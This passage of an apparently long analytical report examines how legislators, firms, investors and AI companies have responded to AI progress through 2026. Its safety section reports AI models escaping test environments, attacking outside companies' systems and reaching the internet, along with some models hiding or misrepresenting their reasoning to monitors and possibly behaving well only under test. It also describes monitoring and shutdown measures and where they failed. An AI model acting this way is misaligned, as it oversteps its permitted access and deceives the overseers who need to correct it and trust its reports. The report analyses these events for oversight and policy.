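| New York's RAISE Act | 24 | 9 | 12 | 46 | Lack of federal law |
| White House accord (voluntary) | 43 to signature, not separable | | 3 to first deadline | 46 | Possibly the 2026 incidents |
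| Federal law on frontier AI | No law yet | | | 45 so far | |

The count for California starts in February 2024, when a state senator introduced SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. Starting the count with SB 53 instead would make the recognition lag look much longer and the decision lag look shorter.

Measured response times depend heavily on the starting date. The EU adopted its rules 14 months after GPT-4, which makes it look much faster than California. California took more than five years if the count starts at GPT-3. A proposal is also only a rough sign that legislators recognize a problem, since they may understand it well before they write a bill, or copy a bill without understanding it. New York's 24 months may reflect its legislative calendar more than its legislators' beliefs.

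Even so, recognition took less than a third of the time in Brussels and about a third in California. Most of the remaining time in Brussels went into negotiating the rules and preparing to enforce them. Recognition took an even smaller share for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which were in the Commission's first proposal. Legislators took 37 months to adopt them, and companies will have another 42 months before the rules apply. Better forecasts of AI wouldn't have shortened either period much.

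For three months after the Medicare breach, the Australian government could not respond because it didn't know about the breach. This recognition lag came from a lack of disclosure, not from officials misjudging the evidence.

### Acting early and too broadly

The AI Act shows how early action can go wrong. Legislators began writing it in 2021, and their draft suited the AI of that year, so they had to add general-purpose models halfway through. The rules for high-risk uses came too early, before anyone had worked out the technical standards that companies would need to follow them.

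Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules without fixing this. On that view, the EU overreacted, and the delay was a partial correction. But the delay is weak evidence that the rules were too strict, because even good rules would have to wait if the standards for them were late.

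Both American governors made similar complaints about bills their legislatures had passed. Hochul wrote that the RAISE Act, as first passed, would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The changes to New York's law could be a sensible correction, a concession to the companies that asked for them, or both.

### Why were governments slow?

Punctuated equilibrium predicts veto points, where any of several people or bodies can block a change, and these clearly mattered. Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Objections from France, Germany, Italy and Spain complicated the EU's negotiations in autumn 2023. China, where few can block the leadership, published binding rules for generative AI in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. But those rules largely concern what chatbots may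 say, and a government that already censors the internet can extend its controls more easily than a democracy can write a new kind of safety law.

Lobbying also played a part. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after technology companies lobbied against parts of it. In New York, Hochul's proposed changes amounted to a complete rewrite, though legislative leaders won some concessions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Lobbying explains the laws' content better than their timing, since SB 53 took effect only three months after Newsom signed it. Companies also don't all want the same laws. OpenAI supported the two laws on AI audits that Newsom signed in September 2026, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

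Competition between governments created pressure both for and against AI regulation. Supporters of the Digital Omnibus cited the need to protect Europe's competitiveness, and Trump's order against state laws cited the burden on American companies. But rivalry between American states may have sped up legislation. California and New York both wanted to set the national standard, and each presented its law as a response to Washington's failure to act.

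Some governments may have decided to wait. After the 2024 veto, Newsom asked for an expert report, received it the following June and signed a law based on it about three months later. That looks like a deliberate wait for information, whether or not the information justified a year's delay. Burnham may also be waiting deliberately, since he plans to settle international principles before writing a British law. The EU's postponement is harder to describe as a deliberate wait, because its institutions had set earlier deadlines and missed them.

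California's twenty-month decision lag fits all of these explanations. After industry lobbied for a veto, the governor vetoed the bill, gave a reason that may have been sound, and then waited for advice. The dates don't show how much each factor contributed to the delay.

A handful of cases cannot show which explanation dominates. They aren't independent, because ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026 affected nearly all of them. They also leave out most of the governments that did nothing. And there were so many incidents in the summer of 2026 that almost any law a governor signed that autumn would have followed one, whatever its cause.

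These cases show that governments do not respond only to shocks. The EU's first proposal, its early work on general-purpose models and California's SB 53 all came without an AI disaster. Visible events may still make governments act faster or go further than they otherwise would. A better test of this would compare many legislatures that were considering similar bills when an incident became public, and check whether those whose voters heard most about it were more likely to pass one.

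## How have firms and investors responded to AI progress?

Firms that use AI have changed much more slowly than the technology, while investors have moved enormous sums, sometimes so abruptly that they may have overreacted. Both should respond faster than governments, because they lose money if they misjudge AI and can act on their own. A company can adopt AI without a vote in parliament, and an investor can trade on AI news within seconds, so slow political procedures can't explain a slow response from either.

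### Adoption by firms

In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Among EU firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat. Firms that use AI often use it in only part of the business. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only about a third said it had begun to spread AI across the organisation. These figures predate the AI models released in 2026, so use is probably higher now.

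The share of American firms using AI grew 2.6-fold in 23 months, while the time horizon grows about 40-fold in the same period at METR's doubling time of 131 days. But a share that starts at 3.7% can't grow 40-fold, and a firm that uses AI once a week counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. In 2025, the revenue of the leading AI companies grew almost fivefold, while the share of European firms using AI grew by half. Much of the revenue growth must therefore have come from consumers or from customers who already used AI and started paying for more of it.

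Slow adoption can make sense because a firm has to do more than buy a model. It has to connect the model to its own data and software, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and have someone check the output. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes. Checking an AI model's attempt takes 20, and if the attempt is wrong, the employee does the task from scratch. With a success rate of 50%, the task takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes on average, so AI saves 10. But if there is also a 2% chance that a mistake slips through and takes ten hours to fix, that adds an average of 12 minutes, and the firm is better off without AI. At a success rate of 80%, AI would save 16 minutes even with the same 2% risk.

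This firm should adopt AI only once the success rate passes about 53%. Until then, an outsider would see no response to years of progress, even though the firm had judged each model correctly. A firm that tried a chatbot in 2024, found it unreliable and never tested another would look the same in adoption statistics, but it would be relying on an outdated estimate.

### More code, but not as much more software

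*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. These results favor AI, but developers with such a target also have a reason to split their work into smaller changes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

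Ordinary bottlenecks could produce a gap of this size. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the release still takes 64 + 36/2.8 = 77 hours, so the team can produce only 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56% more. A manager who counted lines of code would therefore overestimate what AI had done for the firm. But if managers looked only at sales, they might not notice how much the models had improved, and could be unprepared when the models became able to review and test as well.

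### The interest rate argument

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a way to find out what investors expect from AI. They considered two extreme outcomes, which they later defined in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) as world economic growth above 30% a year and human extinction. Both should raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be far richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

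r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for their risk of dying, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

Some evidence supports both parts of the argument, on growth and on the risk of death. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

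At the end of 2022, 10-year and 30-year real interest rates in the US were both only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or bond investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, anyone could profit by betting that rates would rise.

The 30-year real yield rose to about 3% in August 2026, near an 18-year high (Robertson, 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). By early December, the 10-year real yield was 2.95% (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

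These increases are much smaller than the 31% rate, but that rate assumes certainty. A bond is worthless to its owner after human extinction, and almost worthless if everyone has become extremely rich. If investors think there is a probability q that one of these happens before the bond matures in T years, its price falls by a fraction q and its yearly yield rises by −ln(1 − q)/T.

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
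|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23.0 points | 7.7 points |

If investors had put the probability of an extreme outcome at zero in 2022, and AI explained the entire rise in yields since then, they would now put it at about one in eight within ten years and one in three within thirty. A 3% yield is therefore strong evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI soon, but it is compatible with them assigning it a substantial probability over a longer period.

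But AI probably doesn't explain the entire rise. Robertson's sources also point to large government deficits, expected increases in central bank rates and strong economic growth. AI companies may also have pushed rates up simply by borrowing. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. This borrowing reflects what the companies expect from AI, but investors can buy the bonds without expecting AI to transform the economy.

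Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the American budget deficit for higher yields, rather than AI investment. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) cites as further evidence that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. One week is a short period, but later data also support this explanation. The 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), while investors became less enthusiastic about AI shares.

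Halperin, one of the three economists, discussed interest rates in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, high but within historical norms. He thought this rate made 30% growth unlikely any time soon, but that 5% growth, which would still be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

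The theory has critics. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI makes growth jump from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the gains go to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains but expected them only to dampen the rise in rates, because rich people's wish to spend sooner would affect rates most. If Maresca is right, low rates don't show that investors doubt AI.

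### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested whether bond investors respond to individual model releases. They measured how US government bond yields changed in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. To see whether the changes were larger than chance would produce, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

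Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after a release. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time in a window of 30. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus. Forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields clearly fell only around the first group.

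Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should have raised yields. If a simple version of that theory is right, each release made investors expect yearly consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower, or an extreme outcome to be 0.098 points less likely each year. Over 30 releases, growth expectations would have dropped by almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations, including Maresca's model and the possibility that AI makes rich people richer and they save much of the gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also challenge the pessimistic reading, proposing that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this.

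The result also depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the analysis to models that anyone can download, bringing the total to 47. Yields rose by about 0.1 points around these open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. The opposite reactions to two similar technologies suggest that investors care mainly about who will profit from them.

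If the fall in bond yields around closed-model releases is real, it may be a sign of underreaction, because it suggests the news kept surprising investors in the same direction. Anyone who knew the release dates could have profited by buying bonds beforehand. But three years of unusually rapid progress could produce a run of such surprises by chance.

### Booms and sell-offs in AI shares

Share investors have reacted much more visibly. The International Energy Agency expects about $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable (November 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for them, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, November 2026). Spending on this scale is a clear response to AI, but Nvidia's revenue is mostly its customers'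 spending, so it reflects what data centre owners expect to earn rather than what AI's users have gained.

The clearest case of overreaction came in January 2025. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in American history. Investors feared that if good models were cheap to train, AI companies would need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had said in December that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost less than $6 million, and investors mostly ignored this until R1 became famous. Technology companies kept increasing their spending on chips, and in June Nvidia's shares reached a new record.

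The sell-off of late 2026 is harder to judge. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the sell-off's early stage to voters' support for limits on data centres in the American midterm elections. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, three days after the company reported that its revenue had doubled, leaving them 47.5% below their 6 October level (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% on 25 November (The Irish Times, 2026, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*).

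A share price can halve without investors being irrational. In the simplest model, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the difference between the return investors demand and the payout growth they expect. If they demand 8% and expect growth of 6%, the share is worth 50 times the payout. If they lower their growth forecast to 4%, it is worth 25 times. Limits on data centres could justify a change of that size for a chip company, even if AI models keep improving.

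People who call AI a bubble argue that the spending depends on profits that may never come. Chips become outdated within years, so their owners have to earn back the cost quickly, and an increasing share of the money is borrowed. The investment analyst Matt King told Robertson that higher interest rates would start to hurt technology companies as they turned to credit. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue for 2025, which is a reason not to be too confident that profits will fall short. But there could be a bubble even if AI progresses quickly. In the late 1990s, many investors were right that the internet would change the economy but still lost most of their money, because they had paid too much for the companies that built it.

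### What economists expect from rapid progress

Investors and economists may accept that AI will improve quickly but doubt that it will change the economy much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI progress and economic growth separately. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet the median forecast in every group was for yearly American economic growth of 2.5%, only half a point above the typical official or private medium-run forecast.

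The survey then asked respondents to suppose that progress was rapid, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and doing them as cheaply and reliably as humans. Economists expected growth of only 3.5% in this scenario. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. In the expert groups' combined forecasts, AI would cause about half of that decline, or some 10 million jobs. The experts' disagreement came more from differing views about the effects of highly capable AI than from differing views about how fast it will arrive.

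If these economists were convinced that AI will advance rapidly, they would therefore raise their growth forecast by only about a percentage point. If bond investors think the same way, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 implies that real interest rates would also rise by about a point, which is less than they have risen since 2022. So interest rates are weak evidence of whether investors expect rapid AI progress, because rates depend on the economic effects investors expect from it.

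The economists cite slow adoption, bottlenecks in infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. The studies of programmers support this reasoning, since programmers wrote much more code but made only a few more releases. But the bottlenecks in those studies were probably tasks that people still had to do, and in the rapid scenario AI could do most of those tasks too, so past experience is a weaker guide. The models Karger and colleagues review predict anything from an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year to far faster growth than any in history. A forecast of 3.5% could be a serious underestimate, but the error would be about economics, so better evidence of AI's capabilities might not correct it.

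### Is "underreaction" the right word?

Most firms probably aren't underreacting to AI progress, at least on present evidence. The costs of checking AI output and reorganising work would explain their slow adoption, and they have quickly increased spending on AI where it is profitable. Firms that wait would be underreacting if similar firms that adopted early consistently earned more, after accounting for the cost of the change. Firms that still judge AI by a model they tried years ago are underreacting.

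Investors don't make one consistent error either, and neither the stock market nor the bond market supports a confident claim that they underestimate AI as a group. Share prices have apparently overreacted to some dramatic news, in DeepSeek's case after underreacting to the same information for a month. Bond investors may have underestimated AI repeatedly, but the evidence depends on which AI releases are counted and on an unsettled theory of how good news should affect yields.

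## Does safety effort keep pace with AI capability?

AI companies should recognise progress sooner than anyone else, because they test their models before other people see them. Many of their leaders also say publicly that the technology is dangerous, so ignorance would be a poor excuse for spending too little on safety. It is hard to tell whether they spend too little, because nobody keeps complete figures.

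### Counting safety effort

Safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and management attention spent on making AI systems safe. An ideal record would list all four for each year, inside and outside AI companies, alongside the same figures for work on making models more capable. AI companies don't regularly publish figures for their safety budgets or staff, so the available counts are incomplete.

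| Measure | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff (full-time equivalents) | 300 in 2022 | 600 in 2025 | 2-fold in 3 years |
| Other safety staff, such as policy researchers | 100 in 2022 | 500 in 2025 | 5-fold in 3 years |
| Papers on the safety of advanced AI | 9 in 2019 | 954 in 2026 | 106-fold in 7 years |
| Nvidia's yearly data centre revenue | $15 billion to January 2023 | $115 billion to January 2025 | Almost 8-fold in 2 years |

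The staff figures come from lists of organisations known to work on AI safety and estimates of how many people each employs. Readers of the 2025 list soon named organisations it had missed. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the boundary between safety and topics such as fairness is vague. In 2019, five of the nine papers had support from a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 did, so a count of safety organisations misses most of the recent growth.

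There is no complete record of AI safety funding over time either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, 86% of it for AI. Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety among other causes, directed more than $60 million that year, over twice its 2024 figure. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It gave about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 but does not publish every AI safety grant.

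Only isolated figures are available for the computing power spent on safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the AI activity being monitored. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and according to press reports the team never received that much.

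Management attention is even harder to measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies disbanding it. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle biological risks and cybersecurity. This could give safety staff more influence over each team's work, but Constantin objects that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. OpenAI replies that these staff all report to its head of safety.

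### Why a falling share proves little

Spending on AI has apparently grown much faster than the number of people trying to make it safe. This would be a clear sign of underreaction only if safety needed a fixed share of total spending. If a company raises its safety budget from $10 million to $50 million while its total budget rises from $100 million to $1 billion, safety's share halves even though the company spends five times as much on it.

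Whether that is enough depends on the kind of work. A method for detecting deception takes about as much effort to invent for a model with a million users as for one with a billion, so research need not grow in line with spending on chips. The amount of monitoring needed does grow with use, because every extra action by an AI agent is another to check. If OpenAI's 20% is about right and spending on monitoring grew more slowly than use, some activity would go unchecked or be checked less thoroughly.

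Safety and capability spending also overlap. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company can count the cost as either. A better measure would be how much harm another dollar of safety work prevents. Healy and Malhotra judged spending on flood defences this way, but nobody has a credible estimate for AI.

### What companies did as models neared their thresholds

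Since 2023, AI companies have published frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The frameworks include trigger commitments, which are promises to take a stated action when a model reaches a stated capability level. These commitments are a more direct test than budgets of whether safety effort keeps pace, because the companies defined an adequate response in advance.

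| Company | Threshold or promise | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons | Activated stricter safeguards in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Automating the job of an entry-level AI researcher | Removed this threshold in February 2026 and kept a higher one |
| Anthropic | Pausing if safeguards are not ready | Dropped the promise in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers | Turned it into a recommendation for the whole industry in February 2026 |
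| OpenAI | Persuasion | Removed the category in April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Critical ability in cybersecurity | Required stronger safeguards from August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Early warning level for help with cyberattacks | Tested more often and sped up work on safeguards in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation | Added the category in September 2025 |

The companies mostly acted on the thresholds for which they already had workable safeguards. Anthropic's biological safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that the filters were feasible at reasonable cost and that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had pushed it to develop them. The company introduced them without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

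Anthropic is still uncertain how much biological risk its models pose. They now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Even when a company is trying to measure the danger, recognizing it takes longer than the time between models.

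*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, compares Anthropic's old policy with its new one. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. At that point, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the goals in a published safety plan, though it recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument for safety.

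Anthropic's main reason for the changes is competition. It argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also hoped in 2023 that by the time models became this capable, governments would see the danger and help coordinate safeguards. It says they instead moved slowly and put competitiveness first. On this account, Anthropic foresaw the rise in capability reasonably well but misjudged how other institutions would respond.

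*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They note that the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones, and they doubt that the company would ever have paused. They also point out that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if the declaration can force the company to stop.

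This seems right, and it means the old promise was weaker evidence of Anthropic's plans than many readers thought. But the new policy still leaves Anthropic to set most of its own goals and judge its own progress. It does require regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models that only staff can use, which should make an inadequate response easier to spot.

According to its list of versions, the company revised its policy three times between September 2023 and the end of 2025, and four times between February and May 2026, so slow procedure can't explain the changes. A company that can rewrite its policy every few weeks can respond to gradual progress, but it can also loosen a requirement just before having to meet it.

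OpenAI gave a different reason for removing persuasion from its framework, saying it would deal with the risk through rules on how people may use its products. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to show how it complies with new laws, and this one covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). The European code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the same risk, so legal requirements probably led OpenAI to restore part of what it had removed voluntarily.

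### From a threshold to a release in four weeks

OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity is the best example of a company acting on a trend. According to Coulton (2025, *OpenAI*), the company was already planning in December 2025 as though each new model could reach the "High" level of risk. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

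On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It immediately began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, and two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

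The threshold led to quick action, but it is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough for a release after less than four weeks. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders, and no one outside the company has to agree to their decisions.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it said it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

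The company gave two reasons, the attack and the early evidence about Astra, and added that rapid internal progress had made the work more urgent. It was therefore responding to both a sudden event and a measured trend, though the attack probably had the larger effect. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such runs with models above a certain capability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company also began to rewrite its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

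Under the new rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the work (Fortune, 2026). The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately describe what the model is doing.

On 20 September, a research model found a gap in its restrictions and reached the internet. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, so most of the delay came after the alert was acknowledged.

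OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start again with better safeguards rather than resume training the model involved, which is expensive. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is for these documents to be safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

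In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a new system in which a model and its safeguards must pass one review before the model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that central system becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

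OpenAI tightened its rules and fixed a specific weakness after both the July and September incidents, whereas NASA engineers came to accept each new sign of damage to the O-rings. Smaller incidents had less visible effects. The Medicare breach in Australia happened in June, for example, but OpenAI announced no pause until after the attack on Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from testing environments. If many of these happened before July and staff knew about them, the company had a long series of warnings before it changed course. Its record looks better if most happened later or were discovered only in the investigations that followed.

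The pauses were also short, lasting about 25 days in total. At METR's estimates of recent growth, the time horizon increases by between a fifth and just over a quarter of a doubling in that time. This is only a rough guide to how much progress the pauses delayed, because some work continued during them and the largest planned run waited for longer. The pauses probably helped mainly by giving engineers time to repair the safeguards.

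Anthropic did not announce a similar pause in August, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. That looks overconfident, because its own agents also escaped from a test environment and broke into three organisations' systems. But Anthropic has since said that it delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

### What employees believe

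In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some employees think the problem can be solved, while others want to stop training new models. In internal tests, some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

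The employees who spoke to a journalist have seen evidence that nobody outside the companies has, and several of them feared that executives would put profits before safety. Their concern suggests that the companies' plans have changed less than the beliefs of many of their staff. However, their accounts are not a survey, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones.

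OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and the leading companies signed a joint letter about pacing it. Slowing down is difficult because a company that does so alone may lose its lead, and companies that agree to do so together may break competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a slowdown has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. So if companies fail to slow down, that is only weak evidence that their executives misjudge the danger.

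One option under discussion is for companies to keep their most powerful models internal. Anthropic told Mills that this doesn't make the models safe, because the risks start in training and in the company's own use. Keeping the models internal would also limit outside researchers to studying weaker ones and make it harder for governments and the public to see how much capability had advanced.

### Funders and safety organisations

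Safety organisations have fewer commercial reasons to delay, and some have publicly changed their plans. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, said it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research. It had become pessimistic about solving the technical problems in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made governments more willing to listen. In 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people prepare for AI that matches human abilities. It based this decision on the trend in AI capability rather than on one release, and thought such AI could arrive by 2030.

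Two announcements don't show how the whole field behaves, since organisations that kept an outdated plan had nothing to announce. Both groups had also worried about advanced AI for many years, so they may have needed to change their plans only when they revised their estimates of how much time was left.

Funding may soon grow much faster, though more because of donors' wealth than because they have reassessed the risk. The Next Web describes an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, all causes together would receive $37 billion. If just a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year, or $1.7 million for each of the 1,100 people counted in 2025. A lack of suitable people and projects would then limit the field more than a lack of money.

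Money from this source rises and falls with the value of AI companies. It would tend to grow when investors expect faster progress, but it could disappear in a sell-off even if models kept improving. It also gives the organisations that scrutinise AI companies an indirect interest in those companies' success. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving has tried to limit this conflict by directing the proceeds of some investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its funding for AI policy stays independent of the companies the policy would affect.

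### Can AI speed up safety research?

If AI can do safety research, headcounts will understate safety effort more every year. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Safety effort could then grow with capability even if staffing doesn't keep pace.

Companies already use AI for parts of their safety work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI uses automated investigators to check other models' actions for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and teams of models to find weak points in its test environments by trying to break out of them. One of Anthropic's published goals is to develop a way of attacking its own systems, probably with a lot of automation, that would achieve more than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws.

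In tasks like these, it is fairly easy to check whether an attempt worked, for example whether a model reached the internet. An AI agent can therefore try many methods and keep whatever succeeds. But much of safety research consists of deciding what to measure or noticing problems that no existing test covers, and it is harder to tell good ideas from bad ones in that work. A method that works on small models also may not work on the largest ones, which might detect a test and behave well only while it lasts.

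AI also cannot speed up the collection of every kind of evidence. The length of a laboratory trial like the one Anthropic supported depends on how fast people can carry out the experiments, so better models might analyse the results sooner without shortening the trial much.

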